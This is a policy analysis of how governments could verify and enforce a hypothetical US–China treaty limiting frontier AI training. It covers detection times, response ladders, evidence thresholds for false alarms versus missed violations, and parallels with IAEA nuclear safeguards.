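# Speed, false alarms and escalation in enforcing an AI treaty

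## What an AI treaty would forbid and why the timing of enforcement matters

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how capable their AI systems become or how those systems are built. No such treaty is in force. Researchers have worked out what one might contain, mostly with the United States and China in mind. Much of their work is on verification, which is how each side could check that the other complies. Enforcement begins when verification leads a government to suspect a violation, and the government has to decide what to do and how soon.

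Suppose two rival states have agreed not to train any AI model above a fixed size. One state's satellite images show heavy new power lines and cooling equipment at an industrial site that the other never declared as a data centre. A few days later, an engineer who claims to work there tells the first state that the site is training a forbidden model. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, since many lawful buildings need power and cooling, and the engineer may be mistaken, lying, or describing a smaller project that the agreement allows. Inspectors could settle the matter in three weeks. That is soon enough if the training run has four months to go, but a run that finishes in ten days would be over before they reached a conclusion.

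### What the proposals would limit

Most proposals limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of a cap on the total computation used in a training run, the long process in which a model learns from data. They acknowledge that the cap is a stand-in for a better rule. Such a rule might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a detailed safety argument, but they think the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough even to discuss this easily.

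*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach the designers of AI limits, describes a softer version. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors watch it. Development would continue, but each side would have warning of the other's large runs. The violation would be failing to declare such a run, so an accused government could at least end the concealment by declaring the run late and admitting the monitors, whereas under a flat cap it would have to stop the run.

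A limit on training runs also requires a limit on clusters of chips, because a developer can split one run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart think that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so monitors might have to watch fairly small facilities too. One remedy they favour is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and very slow external ones, which would be enough to send answers to users but not to contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

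As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so a fixed cap on computation would allow more capable models than its drafters intended. A draft treaty of November 2025 against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) would therefore also restrict some research, although research is harder to define. Other rules could apply to finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory tests of how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, with large-scale release on hold until its developer has dealt with any risk they reveal.

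### How a violation would come to light

Verification requires inspectors to check that known data centres are doing what their owners declared, and somebody to look for undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. One relies on security features inside the chips, which would log what each chip does. Two use equipment attached from outside, either taps on the cables between chips or sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which all depend on people.

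Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and external devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart are also unenthusiastic about searching for hidden data centres and would rather track chips from the factory onwards.

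The engineer in the example above is therefore the more useful of the two sources, but is only one person. A treaty signed in the next few years would probably rely on this sort of evidence, which is available early but is only suggestive and slow to confirm. Inspectors can confirm it with existing methods, such as visiting, counting chips and installing cameras, if the accused government lets them in. Baker and colleagues point out that if it refuses, the other parties could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. Either rule would strengthen the accuser's case, but the accuser still wouldn't know what is in the building.

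### The clock and the two errors

*Breakout time* is the time from the start of a violation until the violator gains the advantage the agreement exists to prevent. *Detection time* runs from the same start to the first credible sign that something is wrong. In the example, it ended with the satellite images, or perhaps only with the engineer, and by then the forbidden run may have been going for months. The *response window* is the time in which a response can still deny the violator its advantage. In that time, governments have to check the evidence, argue about it in cabinet, consult allies and carry out the response, which may take a while to have an effect.

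A government enforcing the treaty can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a finding of violation against a party that is complying. A *missed violation* is a real one that the other parties fail to detect or act on in time, even if they later become certain of it. Either error can lead to *escalation*, a rise in the severity or scope of a conflict, even if neither side intends it. A state punished for something it did not do may retaliate, and a state that discovers late that its rival has cheated may take drastic action.

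With the same evidence, reducing one of these errors increases the other. A government that acts sooner will catch more real violations but also punish more innocent conduct, and one that waits will do less of both. Better evidence eases the choice, but it usually takes time to gather, and time is short. Gathering it also exposes secrets. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

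The harm from late enforcement depends on whether a lead in advanced AI would last, which nobody knows. If rivals can catch up within a year, a missed violation is a setback, but later penalties still serve a purpose. If the first state to reach some level of capability can keep everyone else from reaching it, there may be no later chance to penalize it. Daley raises the same uncertainty about whether states would sign at all, since a leader that expects a permanent advantage has little reason to warn its rivals. The case for fast and harsh enforcement is much weaker without the assumption that a lead would be permanent.

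### Seven responses compared

A government that suspects a violation can respond with anything from a diplomatic question to an air raid. Proposals often order these responses by severity in a *response ladder*, with each step called a rung. The timings and costs below are rough judgements, since no government has used any of these measures to enforce an AI treaty.

| Response | How fast it works | Whether it can be undone | Cost if the accusation is wrong |
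|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the accused government | Days | Yes | Some ill feeling |
| Inspection of the site | Weeks, or longer if the accused disputes access | Mostly, though inspectors cannot unlearn secrets | Exposure of commercial or military secrets |
| Temporary halt to the suspected run | Hours or days, if the means are in place | Yes | Idle chips and a few lost weeks |
| Sanctions | Months to years | On paper, but trade recovers slowly | Economic losses on both sides |
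| Ending one's own restraint | A day to announce, months to matter | Hardly, once the rival follows | The agreement collapses although nobody broke it |
| Sabotage | Hours to weeks, after long preparation | Partly | An attack on a state that kept its word, and perhaps retaliation |
| Military strike | Hours to days | No | Deaths, and possibly war |

The order is debatable, because a government that resumes its own training may do more lasting harm to the agreement than sanctions would, even though it has attacked nobody. The last column also omits the harm a mild response can do when the accusation is correct. A query alerts the violator that somebody has noticed. It gives the site's managers time to move equipment or alter records, and it may put the engineer in danger.

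A more severe enforcement measure does not necessarily work faster. Sanctions can badly damage an economy and still be useless against a training run that is already under way, because they mostly affect what a country can buy next. American restrictions on chip sales to China illustrate the timescale. In November 2026 the United States tightened them again, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A delay of years is a heavy penalty, but a ban on sales leaves the rival with all the chips it already has. Only the curb on rented computing could interrupt work in progress.

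A temporary halt, by contrast, does little harm to an innocent party, because developers routinely save copies of a model during training and can resume from them. It can take effect within hours, and it stops or at least slows the suspected violation while inspectors do their three weeks of work. But the accused government has to agree to the halt, or the parties must already have built the means to impose it. Baker and colleagues note that some verification tools could double as enforcement tools. They advise requiring several parties to approve any such use, since a state that could switch off its rival's chips unilaterally would hold a weapon. Joint approval takes time unless the parties have settled the conditions in advance. Under Daley's scheme they would roughly do so, by agreeing at the outset on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

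Without such preparation, and so without the halt, a government that believes it has ten days left may learn the truth too late from a query and an inspection. Sanctions and a training programme of its own are slower still, so only sabotage and a strike remain quick enough, and those do the most harm if the government is mistaken. Some strategists would accept this and make the threat of sabotage the main deterrent, a proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Those who reject that approach need to make the mild responses faster, and much of that work has to happen before anyone is suspected of a violation.

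### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

There is no binding international limit on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Governments have issued declarations instead. On 21 September more than twenty leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed it.

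The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Again the United States and China are absent. The text contains no cap on training and no penalties, but a few of its promises would still be useful to an enforcer. The companies promise to build in ways to shut down their own models, even during training, and the governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also commit to sharing information, reporting and early warning systems, though they leave open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

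At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. At the Security Council the next day, he called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres cannot impose any of this, and member states could meet his deadline with a framework that does not limit training runs.

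The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have been holding separate talks. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. (The White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Either government could send queries through such a channel, though the announcement created no duty to answer them. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that both wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. That rule would cover how AI is used but would not restrict its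 development. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting concerns tariffs.

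## How much time a government has to answer a violation

A response to a violation has four stages. Somebody detects a sign of the violation, inspectors or analysts confirm what it means, ministers decide what to do, and officials, engineers or soldiers carry it out. The response is in time if the four stages together take less than the breakout time:

detection + confirmation + decision + implementation < breakout time

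Suppose the forbidden training run at the undeclared site takes six months, and the satellite images and the engineer expose it after two. Inspectors need three weeks, the cabinet and its allies spend another two weeks arguing, and a halt takes a few days to impose. The run therefore stops a little over three months after it began, well short of completion.

A government can shorten the last two stages by preparing, but detection depends on how well the violator hides, and confirmation may depend on whether it lets inspectors in. In its report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2020) warned that officials may need significant time to tell a violation from permitted conduct. Treaty texts are open to interpretation, much of the evidence comes from secret sources, and some states are skilled at concealment.

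Even a confirmed violation may go unanswered. In a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, Edward Ifft called the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. American officials had treated response as a separate problem since at least 1989. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) recounts that their assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, treated collecting information, judging how much cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time as three separate tasks.

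### Why the time shrinks during an honest pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that have agreed to stop developing more capable AI while they continue safety research. One country, the follower, is six months behind the other, the leader. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and slows as the follower gets close. The follower must then rely on its own research, which is slow, so it needs twelve months to close the six-month gap.

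The twelve-month figure is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then fits the rate of diffusion to match.

The leader is still ahead when it resumes development if the detection delay plus the implementation delay is shorter than the follower's catch-up time. It is also ahead if the agreed pause ends before the follower catches up, because it then resumes on schedule whether or not anyone has noticed the cheating. The model has no separate terms for confirming a violation and deciding how to respond, so that time has to be counted in one of the two delays.

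While both sides comply, the capability gap between them stays the same, but the catch-up time shrinks. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Compute therefore quadruples each year, which doubles the speed of research in the model. A follower that starts cheating after a year of compliance does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61. After two years of compliance, it is 5.74 months.

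A treaty whose monitors could reliably detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate at the start and useless a year later, even if neither side had broken a rule or narrowed the gap. In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows. An agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep that time from shrinking, at least until somebody found a way to do more with the same chips.

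### How much monitoring the parties would pay for

Faster detection would make up for the lost time, but it costs money, and both countries must find a voluntary agreement worth its cost. Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1.0 for each, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer in time at 3.2 for the cheat. A country that catches its rival cheating responds by restarting development, which returns both countries to the race. Cheating therefore stops being the better choice once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because its average value is then 2.5, the same as complying.

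Monitors in the model find a secret programme at a constant monthly rate, and a higher rate costs more. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than the race, and a rate of about 5.6 per cent a month would use up all of that gain. At this rate, the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent after 6.89 months, the *critical window*. If the follower can catch up faster than that, no monitoring that both countries would pay for is enough to deter it. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the model no longer supports voluntary cooperation.

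Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, 68 per cent of breakouts would still succeed. That much monitoring would deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but not one that underestimates the monitors or would cheat anyway. On the same numbers, catching nine in ten breakouts at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

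The table shows Gan's figures for the last month of a planned 36-month pause at which cooperation is supportable, under different monitoring costs and implementation delays.

| Implementation delay | Half the baseline monitoring cost | Baseline cost | Double the baseline cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 31.8 | Month 18.9 | Never |
| One month | Month 30.6 | Month 14.8 | Never |
| Two months | Month 25.4 | Month 10.9 | Never |

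At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, because the catch-up time is falling by roughly a quarter of a month every month. Any month between the finding and the restart has this effect, whether inspectors spend it on confirmation or ministers spend it arguing. Cheaper monitoring helps more than any other change in the table. With no delay and half the baseline cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a new breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart.

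Making the agreement more valuable also gains time. If both countries commit to the same safety research as well, and can verify it, the pause becomes safer and the last date in the baseline case moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's own scenario for an American–Chinese agreement, Plan A, includes a five-year pause.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower that relies less on diffusion and more on its own research catches up sooner. In Gan's extreme case, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the two countries could not sustain an agreement even on the first day. At half that cost, the critical window is only 3.45 months, so they could at least begin one.

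If the two sides are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, and monitoring cannot prevent that. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead does not matter. Cooperation would still fail from the start if a decisive advantage required a lead worth six months of full-speed progress, but it would last until month 12.4 if the required lead were twelve months.

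The United States and China look more like the unequal pair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI growth, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap in compute seems larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But one site is a poor measure of a country's compute, and China could narrow the gap before anyone signs a treaty.

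Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months is also close to the recent record. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If compute doubled every three months, the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

### What the dates depend on

The dates get their precision from the model, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The conclusion that time runs out sooner as compute grows holds under a wide range of assumptions, but the figure of month 18.9 comes from only one set.

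In the model, a government can respond to a violation only by restarting development, because there are no inspections, sanctions or sabotage. The model also assumes that a restart in time fully restores the responder's place in the race, which makes responding look easier than it would be. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3 per cent. A leader that believed those figures would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. With these risks and the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

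Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a strategic defeat, but in the physical part of the model an overtaken leader can still finish first. If the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower gets ahead. It then has nothing left to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end point first, which is AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A late response is disastrous only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead, and the model doesn't show whether it could.

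For a treaty's designers, the model's most important omission is false alarms, since it assumes that every finding is true. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors wrongly reported a violation with a probability of 1 per cent a month and that each false report ended the agreement. About 21 per cent of agreements would then end within two years even though both sides complied throughout (1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21). That error rate is substantial compared with the rate at which monitoring finds real cheating in the baseline example, which is only about 3 to 6 per cent a month. Governments could save many of these agreements by checking each report before acting on it, but each month of checking would shorten the agreement's life by about four months.

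### When a violation needs less compute

Gan treats detection as something the parties can always increase, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask at what point it stops working. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they define the *enforcement breaking point* as the amount of compute below which a given policy loses its effect. This threshold matters because, as training methods improve, an agreement has to cover ever smaller facilities to prevent the same danger.

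An enforcer has to keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, stop new chips from being diverted, and find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain manageable as the threshold falls. Inspectors can watch each known chip, and only a handful of firms can make advanced ones. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding undeclared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a site in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. All of this assumes that the state isn't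 hiding the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Coverage from public data is also improving. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put its coverage at 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. But most of these sites are in the United States, and none of their owners had much reason to hide them from a treaty inspector.

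How dangerous such a site would be depends on what the treaty is trying to prevent. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ operations, in the draft treaty of November 2025, to 10²⁷. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them, each running at 40 per cent of that speed, would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. With 100,000 chips, it would pass even the highest limit in less than ten months.

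A violator can cross a legal limit without gaining a decisive advantage. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would have only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the world's largest AI data centre, but as much as the largest had in September 2024. Better algorithms bring a site of a given size closer to being dangerous, which shortens breakout time. They also let a violator use smaller sites, which take longer to detect.

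### How long it takes to build and to train

A violator that must first build a data centre gives its rivals more warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses construction times to set the notice period for withdrawing from an agreement. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre. The signatories need to be free to resume development before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site takes twelve months, and the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice.

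The shorter figure matches xAI's account of its first Colossus site. According to *Our gigafactory*, the company was told to expect 24 months, but it finished in four and then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. Most projects are slower. The large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt. These figures depend partly on judgement, since Epoch AI infers many of the dates from permits and satellite images.

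Construction times overstate how long a government has to answer a violation. A gigawatt site is about a hundred times larger than the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and a state that wants to hide its work would build something smaller or put its chips in an existing factory. A signatory that already has large data centres can break the agreement without building anything, by changing what it runs in them. Its breakout time is then only the time it takes to develop the model.

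The time a government has to answer a violation has probably been getting shorter, because AI models are improving faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Epoch AI's index of overall capability also shows faster progress since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer) appeared. The leading models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training.

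These trends come from companies racing openly with all the chips they can buy. A secret programme with a fraction of the chips would move more slowly, but it would benefit from the same improved methods and from AI models that can do more of the research. Cabinet decisions and inspections are not getting faster at a comparable rate. A response time that is adequate when governments sign a treaty may therefore become too slow before the treaty expires. Gan suggests that the treaty include a detection standard that tightens over time, or an earlier date for the scheduled restart.

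## How strong the evidence must be before acting

A government with little time will often have to decide before it is certain. How much doubt it should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An *evidence threshold* is the probability of a real violation above which the government responds in a given way. In the simplest case, it can be found with a short calculation.

Let p be the probability that the violation is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation, or miss for short. If the government acts, it is wrong only if the accused is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, it is wrong only if the accused is guilty, and its expected cost is pM. Acting is the better choice when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which is the same as

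p > F / (F + M)

If missing a violation and acting on a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent probability that a violation has occurred. It falls to 10 per cent if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90 per cent if a false alarm is nine times as bad.

### Why each response has its own threshold

A false alarm does little harm if the response is a diplomatic query, and very great harm if it is an air strike. The other term in the formula, M, also varies with the response, because some responses work better than others. For each rung of the response ladder, M should be the harm that the response would avert if the violation were real.

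The table applies the formula to a run that is nearly complete. The numbers are invented and use a scale on which a completed violation does 100 units of harm.

| Response | Cost if the accused is innocent | Harm averted if the violation is real | Evidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Temporary halt | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| Sanctions | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Military strike | 300 | 90 | 77% |

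Sanctions need slightly stronger evidence than a strike here, although they do far less damage, because they would come too late to achieve much. If the run had a year left and sanctions could avert 60 units of harm, their threshold would fall to 40 per cent. Whether the evidence is good enough therefore depends on the action being considered. The satellite images and the engineer's report in the opening example could justify a query the same day, and perhaps a halt, but they would be far too weak to justify a strike.

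### How often an alarm is real

A test with low error rates can still produce alarms that are nearly all false if violations are rare. Suppose monitors test 200 data centres once a month, and the test flags 95 per cent of sites that are breaking the rules and 1 per cent of those that are not. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one of the 200 starts a violation.

The monitors carry out 2,400 tests a year, so a 1 per cent error rate produces about 24 false alarms. They can expect a little under 0.05 true alarms a year (0.05 × 0.95), so only about one alarm in 500, or 0.2 per cent, is real. A minister who hears that the test is 95 per cent accurate may well conclude that the accused is 95 per cent likely to be guilty, which overstates the probability by a factor of nearly 500.

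More tests help a great deal. A guilty site has a 95% chance of testing positive and an innocent one has a 1% chance, so each independent positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 95.

| Positive tests in a row | Probability that the violation is real | How often an innocent site gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 24 times a year |
| Two | 16% | About once in four years |
| Three | 95% | About once in 400 years |

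If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent. Under the formula, the government should then use force after two positive tests, even though the accused is probably innocent. The expected cost of acting is 0.84F, and that of doing nothing is 1.42F. But a government that followed this policy would attack an innocent site about every four years and a guilty one about every 22 years.

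### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is the option of waiting. It compares acting now with never acting, but the government can usually test again first. In the example, a third test would clear 99 per cent of the innocent sites and miss only 5 per cent of the guilty ones, which would cut the expected loss from 0.84F to 0.08F. Waiting for the result is better unless there is more than a 56 per cent chance that the violator will finish before it arrives. Baker and colleagues propose such a second look for ambiguous findings. Monitors would use more inspections, interviews and analysts at the suspicious site than they could use at every site. Either finding clearer evidence or failing to find it would reduce the doubt.

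A second test is worth much less if it can go wrong for the same reason as the first. If a lawful factory has cooling equipment that looks like a data centre's, it will still look that way when monitors test again next month. Suppose that one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause of this kind, which produces a positive result every time. After three positive tests in a row, the probability of a violation is then below 2 per cent, instead of the 95 per cent it would be if the tests' errors were independent. Monitors therefore learn more from changing the method than from repeating it. The six verification approaches that Baker and colleagues describe would be useful because they are largely independent.

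Reports gathered by different methods can still come from the same source. An intelligence agency and a whistleblower programme might both hear from the same engineer. In 2003, American claims that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, who had invented his account.

Deception also makes test results weaker evidence. A detection rate of 95 per cent probably comes from trials on sites that nobody was trying to hide. If concealment reduces it to 20 per cent, and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, a positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 20 instead of 95, and a negative result is almost no evidence of innocence. A violator can also divide its project into small steps, none of which is suspicious enough to reach the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest answering ambiguous findings with a partial penalty, or with a full one imposed at random, so that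 a violator could still expect a heavy penalty for many small violations. A third party that wanted the two governments to fight could also plant evidence against one of them.

Finally, the formula assumes that acting against a guilty party does the acting government no harm, but a guilty party can retaliate too. If R is the harm from that retaliation, the threshold becomes F / (F + M − R). With M at nine times F, the threshold is 10 per cent when R is zero, 20 per cent when R is five times F, and 50 per cent when R is eight times F. Once R reaches M, no amount of evidence justifies the response, so the government needs a different response rather than better intelligence.

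### How a deadline changes the threshold

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* is a standard method for deciding when to stop testing. He developed it during the Second World War for quality control in factories, but it can also be used to judge whether a site is violating a treaty. The inspector sets an upper and a lower bound and updates the odds of a violation after every result. If the odds pass the upper bound, the inspector concludes that the site is in violation. If they fall below the lower bound, the inspector clears the site. Otherwise, the inspector takes another sample. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average.

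In the example of the 200 sites, each negative result divides the odds of guilt by about 20. If a site tests positive and then negative, its probability of guilt falls from 0.2 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and the monitors could reasonably drop the case. If a site tests positive twice and then negative, the probability is just under 1 per cent, which is low but still well above where it began.

Wald's bounds stay fixed because the tester can keep sampling for as long as necessary. Governments enforcing a treaty have limited time and may not know how much. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied decisions with uncertain deadlines. They showed that, for a large class of such deadlines, the best threshold for evidence falls steadily over time, so the decision-maker should demand strong evidence early on and accept weaker evidence later.

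*Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) gives a related result for a tester who can take only a limited number of samples. The best policy uses a running threshold while more samples are available, then switches to a terminal threshold at the last one. The terminal threshold is the same as the simple formula, since it depends only on the prior probabilities and how harmful each of the two errors would be. The formula is therefore right for a government that has to decide immediately, but too permissive for one that can still gather evidence.

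The table shows the size of the effect for the 200 sites, again treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. It assumes that further tests are free and that waiting until the deadline does no harm.

| Tests left before the deadline | Strike at once above | Drop the case below |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 98% | 0.001% |
| One | 69% | 0.1% |
| None | 10% | 10% |

With one test left, striking immediately makes sense only if the probability of a violation would stay above 10 per cent even after a negative result, which requires a probability above 69 per cent before the test. If a site is at 16 per cent after two positive tests, it therefore makes sense to wait if another test is possible and to strike if it is not.

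This makes the estimate of the deadline as important as the evidence against the accused. A government that wrongly believes its time has run out will lower its threshold from 69 to 10 per cent without learning anything new about the site. Estimates of breakout time could easily be wrong by months, because they rest on guesses about algorithms, chips and hidden facilities. An analyst who wanted a strike could also get the threshold lowered by exaggerating the urgency, without exaggerating the evidence.

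Investigators with more time can keep requiring strong evidence before they act, which is one reason to halt a suspected run during an investigation. Testing more often also provides more evidence before a deadline, but Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most verification methods rises roughly in proportion to their speed. Weekly tests of the 200 sites would cost about four times as much as monthly tests and would produce 104 false alarms a year instead of 24.

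### The error rates that nuclear inspectors accept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives two standard detection probabilities for checks on a plant's material accounts, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). Inspectors use them to decide how many items to sample. They usually set the false-alarm probability at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of discrepancies they must investigate.

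The agency also sets goals for how soon it should detect a diversion. In the 2001 edition, these are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation before use in a bomb. The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, however, that time is only seven to ten days, so detection can come too late even in this mature system. A state that diverted the metal just after an inspection could have the components ready weeks before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

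Measurement error limits how low the error rates can be. A *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kg for plutonium. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, the expected error in balancing the accounts of a plutonium reprocessing plant is about 1 per cent. If such a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, a typical error would be 8 kg, equal to the significant quantity.

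If errors are normally distributed, a test that gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time would detect the loss of 8 kg only about 26 per cent of the time. To detect it 90 per cent of the time, the inspectors would have to accept a false alarm at about 61 per cent of stocktakings. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the inspectors need better measurements, shorter intervals between stocktakings or another kind of evidence, such as seals and cameras.

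The IAEA can tolerate a 5 per cent false-alarm rate because an alarm leads to more checking. It calls a suspicious finding an *anomaly*, a term that covers broken seals, missing records and refusals to let inspectors in. According to the 2022 edition, an anomaly found by seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that anybody removed material, and inspectors find out by measuring the material itself. At a 5 per cent rate, the 200 data centres would produce 120 false alarms a year, which would be a nuisance if each led to a visit but disastrous if each led to sanctions.

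The IAEA also adjusts how closely it watches a country based on what it already knows. Where inspectors have concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, the agency may allow itself longer to detect a diversion. An AI inspectorate could do the same for countries with few chips and a record of openness, and concentrate on the others. Rivals would probably object to unequal treatment, but testing every site equally often would spend most of the budget where violations are least likely.

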